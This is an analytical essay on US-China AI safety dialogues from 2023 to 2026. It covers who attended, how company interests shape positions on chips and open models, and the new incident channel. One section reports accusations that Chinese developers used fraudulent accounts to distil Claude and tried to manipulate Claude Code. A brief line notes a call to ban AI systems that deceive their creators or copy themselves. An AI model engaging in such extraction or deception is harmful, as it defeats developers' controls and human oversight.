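In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that AI companies had held confidential talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent scientists and policy experts, according to a summary in Il Sole 24 Ore, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions, not from companies as the headline suggests.

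ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's main model developers at the time, were absent. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, DailyAI reported. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, brokered the meetings. It specializes in conflict regions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. One participant said the organizers had informed the White House and the British and Chinese governments beforehand.

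Another participant said that the world could not set standards for AI safety unless "this set of actors" agreed, and that others would easily follow if they did. The first claim was fair as it applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, but expecting others to follow easily was optimistic, because nobody in Geneva could speak for a large Chinese developer.

Company staff and state-linked academics bring different knowledge to such talks. An Anthropic scientist could explain how the company tested its models and, with permission, what it planned to change. A Tsinghua professor could share research results and a good sense of what Chinese ministries might accept, but could not describe ByteDance's tests. The Americans therefore had little chance of learning how the main Chinese developers worked, while the Chinese participants could learn something about American developers.

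Companies also bear most of the risk of disclosure in such a meeting, because a professor with no product has fewer secrets to protect. Someone who works on an unreleased model can give away a secret with a careless answer, or even by suddenly declining to answer.

The two sides might also misunderstand each other's authority. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than Americans do, and warn that this may limit what the Chinese participants can say and change how others interpret it. They also advise organizers to make sure everyone understands how little influence some participants have over their own institutions. Suppose a Tsinghua professor endorsed a safety test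 and Baidu then released a model without it. An American who had taken the professor for a spokesperson might suspect bad faith, even though the professor had no say in Baidu's decision.

Soviet academicians in the 1980s had a similar relationship with their government, but that government also owned the weapons laboratories. A Chinese academic's message has to reach a ministry and then a private company, and much of its content may be lost on the way.

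The arrangement in Geneva had some advantages. Academics have less commercial interest in the outcome, and their links to the state give them access to officials that an engineer at Tencent might not have. Some state-backed researchers also know a lot about testing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026).

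Chinese companies do work with American ones on other subjects. Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing security standards for large language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. The standards cover problems such as data leaks and model tampering. A company can discuss these problems without revealing what its best model can do, and its customers probably want them solved.

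### The official round of May 2024

After Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one.

The choice of leaders matches the usual American complaint about the meeting. According to Singer, the United States brought technical experts who wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and what they might achieve.

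These explanations are compatible but point to different remedies. If the main problem was a lack of Chinese technical experts, Beijing should send some next time. If it was poor preparation, diplomats need to agree on the agenda before anyone travels. Hass's explanation is probably more important, because a Chinese delegation of engineers could still have had instructions to talk about chips. Both accounts are American, and a Chinese diplomat might say that access to chips was a reasonable subject for talks about AI and that the Americans refused to discuss it.

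The 1958 Conference of Experts also opened with a dispute about its purpose, but it recovered within days, and both delegations included scientists who could do the technical work. In 2024 the Americans would have had few technical counterparts to work with even if the diplomats had settled the agenda.

Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, said that the real test of the talks was whether they would continue, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The Biden administration never held a second round, and officials did not resume the dialogue until September 2026.

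At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached one understanding on AI, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, cites news coverage of the agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

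The Lima understanding did not need any company's consent, because each government owns its warheads and commands the officers who would launch them. The presidents had the same authority on this subject as their Cold War predecessors. They could also agree on the principle without revealing how their command systems worked. But the statement gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance, and it did not limit what any company could build.

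### Counting participants by employer

Two series of talks have published lists of names and employers, which allow a rough count. The International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the statements from its first four meetings. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) gives the list from an October 2025 meeting in Beijing.

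The table classifies people by the first post listed beside their names. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, has no post listed in the safety lists, so the table counts her as a former official.

| Employer | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | Digital economy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other firms | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
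| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 12 |
| Nonprofits, think tanks and associations | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments and international bodies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Former officials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No employer listed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 31 | 32 | 24 |

Five people who worked for frontier companies provided 6 of the 106 signatures on the four safety statements. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie worked for the Chinese developer Zhipu, Li Hang for ByteDance and Zhu Yibo for StepFun, a smaller Chinese developer. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the only one from an American company, signed twice. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek signed any of the statements.

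This reverses the imbalance in Geneva, where American companies came and Chinese ones did not. As Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng was also senior enough to commit the company. The Beijing statement he signed called for a ban on developing systems that could copy or improve themselves without human control, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. But scientists wrote the statement at a private meeting, and Zhang's signature did not oblige Zhipu to do anything. The US government put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List in early 2025.

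Company executives mostly saw the safety statements after the scientists had drafted them. In Beijing, the scientists presented their proposals to senior officials and chief executives on the second day. They held similar meetings in Shanghai in 2025, after agreeing on a statement in which they asked for mandatory safety evaluations of advanced models and continued monitoring after release. Two of the 32 signatories came from the companies that would have to do this work.

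A fifth meeting took place in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) singles out four signatories, all of them professors. The declaration warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Professors can judge this fairly well from released models, but the companies know more about the models coming next.

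The digital economy dialogue had more business people, but their companies were not suited to a discussion of frontier models. The American delegation included executives from an insurer and a private equity firm, and the Chinese one included an executive of a silicon company. Naomi Wilson represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, which can explain its members' views on export rules but cannot show how a member tests a model.

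These figures depend on who counts as frontier company staff. Ten of the signatories were from two state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another was Dan Hendrycks, who runs a safety nonprofit and whose second listed affiliation is as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Including all 11 would raise the total from 6 to 17 of the 106, or 16%, but would add no full-time employees of American companies.

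Some participants had useful experience that their job titles don't show. Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation on the digital economy, is listed as a visiting professor but was once the US director of national intelligence. Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor, is a former president of Baidu. Company and university roles in China also sometimes overlap, as with Tang Jie, who is both Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua.

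A list of signatories also doesn't fully show who attended. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but did not sign. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, on the website of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, has a separate list for Venice that includes Zhang Ya-Qin, whom the first list omits. Many people signed more than one statement, and several, including the Canadian professors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, work in neither the United States nor China.

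The count's most serious limitation is that it includes only meetings with public lists of participants. Companies may prefer meetings without such lists, as they apparently did in Geneva. The table is good evidence that few people from frontier companies contributed to the best-known public statements, but it cannot show how often company staff talk to Chinese experts in private.

### More engineers, and more discretion

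Several people involved in the talks want more technical experts to take part. Xu and Sun, who work at an American think tank and at Tsinghua, argue that foreign policy and military experts tend to narrow the discussion to geopolitics. Industry scientists know how companies build and use the systems, and they could work on specific problems such as safety benchmarks. In 2025, delegates from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner recommended a high-level dialogue between "leading labs and AI safety experts" on the danger that humans lose control of AI, although no leading developer had sent anyone to the meeting where they proposed it. They also asked both governments to include more technical experts in official delegations.

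Singer, who organizes Track 2 talks between American and Chinese AI experts, says that involving the companies would also help officials avoid revealing trade secrets or details that could help somebody misuse a model. Officials comparing methods of "red teaming," in which testers try to make a model misbehave, may not recognize such details, but the developer can point them out. Singer adds that governments should remember that the companies have their own interests. A company that helps decide what is too sensitive to discuss could easily include embarrassing test results.

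Xu and Sun are less convincing when they suggest that collaboration between scientists can help depoliticize the talks. At the second Geneva technical meeting in 1959, American and Soviet scientists disagreed about seismic data partly because their governments needed different answers. Company researchers could face the same pressure from their employers. The better argument for inviting company researchers is that they can correct factual mistakes, which is useful even in a thoroughly political meeting.

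Guest and colleagues accept in their guide that the talks need technical people, who make up most of the participants in the dialogues they describe. They are more concerned that these people might let slip information that could spread dangerous knowledge, as Guest and Williams also warned, and speed up the most advanced work. The guide therefore recommends choosing participants who will follow rules against sharing technical specifics, and concentrating on conceptual questions. It also recommends people with good connections to the institutions the talks are supposed to influence.

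Those two criteria can conflict. A senior engineer at OpenAI or DeepSeek is well connected but knows the details that organizers want to keep out of the discussion. A professor is a safer choice but has less influence over the next model. The guide does not claim that one list of criteria will suit every meeting. Its recommendations are based partly on the authors' judgment, since little research on AI dialogues existed in 2023.

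Guest and colleagues firmly recommend that participants never reveal who said what, but they are less sure about hiding the names of those attending. Participants may reasonably fear being accused of consorting with a rival, and secrecy protects them from this. In the 1960s the Johnson administration avoided the Pugwash conferences because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. But secrecy also denies participants public credit for working on safety and makes the meeting less credible. Paul Berg, who organized a 1975 conference on the risks of genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers could publish some names and withhold others.

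The guide assumes that governments will know who attends, so the secrecy is only from the public. That seems right for US–China talks, since an unannounced meeting would damage the participants much more if officials discovered it later than if they had known about it from the start.

Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the guide, had a chance to apply this advice at the Safe AI Forum, which he co-founded. The forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the first of which took place on October 31, 2023, the day the guide came out. It accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, in line with the guide's warning about funding. The guide notes that Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because a major donor had a reputation for favoring communism. Independence from the companies makes the dialogues' statements easier to trust, but it does not help bring in company researchers.

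The guide also recommends inviting people from other countries and meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore. Singapore has since hosted conferences on AI safety research that attracted company staff from both countries. The public participant list for the April 2025 meeting (SCAI, 2025) includes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), the report of a second conference held in May 2026, names a contributor from the Chinese technology company Huawei. These were large international gatherings about research priorities, so nobody had to defend a national position or promise to limit a model. That probably made it easier for the companies to let their employees attend.

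## From 2025: what companies stand to gain or lose from the talks

Talks with China could affect the sales of a frontier company that sends a researcher to them. Governments might loosen the limits on chip exports, require tests before a company releases a model, or restrict models that anyone can download. American companies disagree about these questions, so a Chinese official can't assume that one company's view represents the industry's.

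### Chips for China

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that licensed sales preserve American influence and that restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't want the United States to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

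Each policy suits the company that recommends it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them, though either policy could still be right. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts also predict that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. But Beijing also wants Washington to lift the controls, so their prediction is not independent support for Huang.

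OpenAI used to press for chip controls but has since gone quiet, according to Stan's *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (2026), which relies on what aides and lobbyists told Politico. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose representative joined the 2025 dialogue on the digital economy, has opposed tougher controls. It represents companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A Chinese delegate could easily have left that dialogue with an impression of American industry that Amodei would reject.

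Even Nvidia did not act in line with its argument for long. In November 2026 it stopped selling AI chips to China although Washington had approved the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Its chair, Harvey Jones, said national security concerns were changing the market. Two weeks later Huang was defending licensed sales.

Officials discussing limits on AI would want to know how much computing power China has. Nvidia's interest matters here too, because the company knows more than most about where its chips go. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, based partly on the fact that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. Some of that gap has innocent explanations,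 since China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells supply-chain data and so benefits when people worry about hidden shipments.

Chinese developers have even more urgent interests. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has restricted their use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers by requiring licenses. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the rule could delay it into 2027. A researcher from either company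 would have a strong reason to raise export controls at a safety meeting, as Chinese diplomats did in Geneva in 2024.

### One race, several sales pitches

Many American companies agree that the United States must win an AI race with China, but they favor very different policies. Nvidia wants to sell chips, arguing that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Amodei would withhold them so that China does not build "powerful AI first." The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, warns that a patchwork of state AI laws would give China a chance to pull ahead.

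OpenAI has used the race with China to argue for the widest range of policies. Its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry as a reason for faster data-center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Sam Altman had already made a similar argument in 2017, when he told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

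When companies share a premise and each derives a policy that helps its own business, their business interests probably explain the policies better than the premise does. The premise is also doubtful. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power into one state project either. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

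This evidence counts against a Chinese government crash program, though a published plan would not reveal a secret program. It does not show that Chinese models are far behind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that a US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models. Companies can compete closely for customers even if their governments are not racing to reach a single goal first.

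Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic. These links do not seem to have softened its coverage of the company much here, since the article criticizes Amodei's version of the race along with everyone else's.

Talk of a race has also hurt people on the Chinese side who want stronger safety rules. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the new American AI plan to a group that included Samm Sacks. The plan's opening line describes a race for "global dominance," which the participant said made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

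OpenAI's position on regulation is unclear. Greg Brockman, one of its leaders, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda." Yet Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested using America's lead to build a system of international oversight, possibly including China. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. A company can consistently want light rules at home and a treaty abroad, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask which of the two OpenAI would spend money on.

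### Who benefits from open models

In July 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones. American supporters of open development blamed frontier companies, especially Anthropic, for pushing the Trump administration to favor closed models. Amodei replied that he was not against open models but objected to selling chips to China, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

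Anthropic has a serious argument that open weights are dangerous, because a company can switch off a closed model or block a user but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument also favors companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic. Moonshot uses open weights to win foreign users, so its researchers have an interest in playing down the danger.

American policy may have strengthened the Chinese position. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that every new American power over model releases makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access. That fear is reasonable after the June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. A rule against releasing the weights of very capable models would therefore hurt Moonshot much more than Anthropic, even if it applied equally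 to both countries.

### Accusations of copying

The most serious dispute between American and Chinese AI companies is over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In a memo to a congressional committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

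In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made their own accusations against six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations against each. The table shows the agencies' claims beside the counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Chinese developer | What the US agencies allege | Exchanges with Claude in Anthropic's February count |
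|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Extraction of written-out reasoning and training data; attempts to manipulate Claude Code | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 | Not included |
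| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 | Not included |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 | Not included |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies that Anthropic accused, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. It may have learned more than that share suggests, because some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and such reasoning is especially useful for training. MiniMax reacted fastest, redirecting nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

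Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders cannot check the logs, but there is some separate evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One of the people who spoke about the delay to Z.ai's model blamed it partly on better American defenses against distillation. Neither source proves that a particular company used fake accounts, but together they make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the problem.

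China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. The ministry has a point about the technique, which Anthropic itself calls legitimate and widely used. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. But the ministry did not answer the more specific complaint that the Chinese companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service.

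Many people had little sympathy for Anthropic's complaint, and *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a notably skeptical reaction online. In September 2025 the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement makes Anthropic a poor judge of other people's copying, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were real.

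A better reason for caution is that Anthropic used its findings to defend chip controls, a policy it already wanted. Fast progress in China looks like evidence that the controls do not work, but Anthropic argued that this progress depended significantly on copying from American models, and that copying on this scale itself needs advanced chips. The data on the accounts can be accurate even if Anthropic is wrong to conclude that the controls remain justified.

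These accusations would make a meeting between company researchers awkward. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular people at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An Anthropic employee might meet one of these people at the talks. The agencies also named Zhipu (as Z.ai) and StepFun, which both had staff among the signatories of the safety statements from Beijing and Shanghai.

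Joint testing would be harder still. Americans can download Kimi K3, but Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer cannot buy access to run its own tests. The US agencies also suggested that companies secretly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. They wanted companies to tell legitimate researchers about this, but a Chinese tester who got an odd answer would have trouble knowing whether it had been altered.

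Some Chinese experts have the opposite worry, that joint tests would let Americans collect intelligence on Chinese companies, according to Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in Track 2 talks. They would not accept tests with access to a model's weights and training data because such tests would reveal too much, but tests without that access might not reveal enough for either side to trust the results.

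### How close each company is to its own state

Anthropic has also quarreled with the American government. By early 2026 Claude was in use in classified government systems, and Anthropic accepted lawful national security work except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, objected because it did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful uses.

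Scientists at Los Alamos could hardly have had this dispute. They could advise against a weapon, and some did, but they could not set conditions on how the government used the bomb. The dispute is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic is not simply an arm of the American state.

It probably does less to reassure anyone in Beijing, because the limit on surveillance protected Americans, and a Chinese official would notice that it did not cover foreigners. Reports in June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An Anthropic safety researcher may have had nothing to do with that work, but the Chinese delegation would still be talking to an employee of a company whose product may be helping to break into Chinese computers.

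Chinese company researchers are closer to state scientists in their permission to speak than American company researchers are. Beijing can press a developer through party channels, security reviews, compulsory model registration, government purchases and the allocation of computing power. When the American agencies published their accusations in September, the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries and an embassy spokesman replied, but none of the six companies answered reporters' requests for comment.

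But unlike a weapons laboratory, a Chinese frontier company has investors who expect a return, competes with other Chinese companies for engineers, and owns its methods. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers "state steering" to ownership partly because a takeover could drive away the best researchers and slow the work. Even the American agencies alleged only that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness," not that Beijing ordered it, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

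American companies have meanwhile moved toward their government. The executive order of June 2026 offers them a voluntary 30-day process for giving officials access to a model before release, and several executives reportedly believe that the government now expects them to take part. President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership stakes in the leading companies. Company researchers in both countries therefore fall somewhere between private experts and state scientists, although the two countries still differ greatly, especially in how freely a researcher can criticize the government.

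This makes vetting difficult, because governments have less control over company participants than they had over weapons scientists with security clearances. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid unproven allegations of a link to Chinese espionage, which Beijing denies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). President Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Any government that sends company staff to talks will need a way to handle such allegations quickly and fairly. If suspicion alone is enough to exclude people, the talks could lose anyone who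 has done business in both countries, and these people often know the other side best.

### When to believe a company with something to sell

It would be a mistake to ignore companies whenever they have an interest, because almost everyone who knows how to build a frontier model has one. An interest does not make a statement false. It makes the statement less informative, because the company might have said the same thing anyway. In terms of probability, a listener should update like this:

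new odds that the claim is true = old odds × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose a company might make a claim that helps its sales 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. A listener who started out 50% confident in the claim should become only 53% confident after hearing it. Suppose instead that the company warns that its best product is too dangerous to sell widely. Because this warning costs the company money, it might give it only 30% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. The same listener should then become 91% confident. These numbers are invented, and real listeners would argue about them, but the large difference between the two results shows why costly warnings deserve more attention.

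Anthropic's handling of Mythos comes fairly close to the second case. It kept the model from the general public because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but the sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because sounding too powerful to release is good advertising for a model and the company later sold a public version. Anthropic also risked the goodwill of a very large customer when it refused some military uses.

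Amodei's position on chips is much weaker evidence by this standard. Keeping chips from China hurts Anthropic's competitors and does Anthropic little obvious harm. Its refusal to serve Chinese companies loses it sales, but also makes copying harder. Evidence from elsewhere is more useful for assessing these policies. Moonshot, for example, reportedly expects slower releases if it loses overseas computing power, which suggests that such limits can slow Chinese developers but doesn't show that slowing them would make anyone safer.

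Nvidia's halt in sales shows that a costly act can have several explanations. The company may have given up Chinese revenue because it had come to see the sales as dangerous. But it was also under political pressure over its compliance with export rules, and stopping may simply have been the safer choice for the board.

Safety rules are the hardest case, because they can cost a company money and still improve its competitive position. If a testing requirement cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $30 billion would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20% and might give up. The large company's support for the rule would then be poor evidence that the danger is real.

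A large company's view on exemptions for small developers can help show whether its concern about safety is sincere. If it wants small developers to follow lighter rules, it gives up much of the advantage it would have over them under strict rules, so its concern is easier to believe. But a company that opposes exemptions may also be sincere, because small developers can sometimes build dangerous models.

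Some Chinese observers apply similar reasoning to the United States as a whole. According to Geopolitechs, they think Washington asks for negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is large. The author adds a commercial reason for suspicion, which is that Americans will want Chinese companies to slow down if reviews before release slow American ones. This is probably true, but someone sincerely worried about safety would want the same thing, since a dangerous model could cause harm in both countries wherever it was built.

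As with Teller and the Livermore laboratory, checking a claim helps more than guessing at the motive behind it. When nobody can check, a listener can at least consider each claim separately. The Cairo Review criticizes Anthropic for combining two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China. A Chinese scientist could accept the first on the evidence and still reject the second. An Anthropic researcher who wanted to be believed in Beijing would do well to argue only for the first.

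## 2026: officials negotiate while company chiefs speak in public

When the United States and China resumed talks on AI in 2026, both governments put their lead trade negotiators in charge. The heads of frontier AI companies spoke at the United Nations, and some attended banquets with the leaders, but none of them appears as a participant in published accounts of the negotiations.

### From Beijing to a bank in Manhattan

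President Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first published nothing equivalent. Asia Society took this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared. Washington's silence may also have been political, since the Trump administration disliked limits on AI and had little reason to advertise talks about them.

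That summer, four people told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the talks to start modestly, with the two sides trying to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

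Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, held the first round with Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on Sunday, September 20, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The bank lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, and it took no part in the talks. Working-level teams continued into Monday. Stanciuc does not name their members, but if either side brought anyone who had tested an AI model, that person was probably on one of those teams.

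The public knew much more about the Conference of Experts in 1958, including the delegates' names and employers. Technical staff may have been present in New York, but outsiders can't judge whether the two delegations knew enough to discuss the topics on the agenda.

The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Companies would have to do most of that sharing.

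Greer said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were off the agenda. Chinese diplomats had wanted to discuss those controls in Geneva in 2024, and excluding them probably kept the new talks from following the same course. It also meant Beijing was discussing AI without getting the concession it most wanted.

Little seems to have been settled that weekend. Li called the talks "not bad." In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited someone connected with the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November.

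China's commerce ministry described the meeting as part of the regular trade consultations, then in their eighth round, according to Global Times. Asia Society had predicted that where each government placed the dialogue would show how it thought about the problem, and both placed it in the trade talks. This arrangement is practical because Bessent and He meet often and each can get a decision from his president. But the two countries often quarreled over tariffs and rare earths, and another such quarrel could interrupt the discussion of AI.

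### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Xi Jinping came to Washington later that week, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of the visit. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI. It also said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The White House promised another exchange "by" November 2026, and the State Council promised one "in" November. These small differences suggest that each government wrote up the deal for its own audience.

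Neither text defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

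Yuyuan Tantian listed what the November round should settle. The two countries would first need to agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. The last item goes well beyond Bessent's description of the channel, because accepting consequences would make reporting an obligation, and the Trump administration was wary of obligations.

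Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On the morning of the summit, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is," and claimed that China felt the same way. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

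Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which is helpful up to a point. When Moscow asked about a missile, the White House could find out from its own armed forces whether they had launched one. But the Treasury will probably have to call a company to answer a question from Beijing about an AI agent that is behaving strangely.

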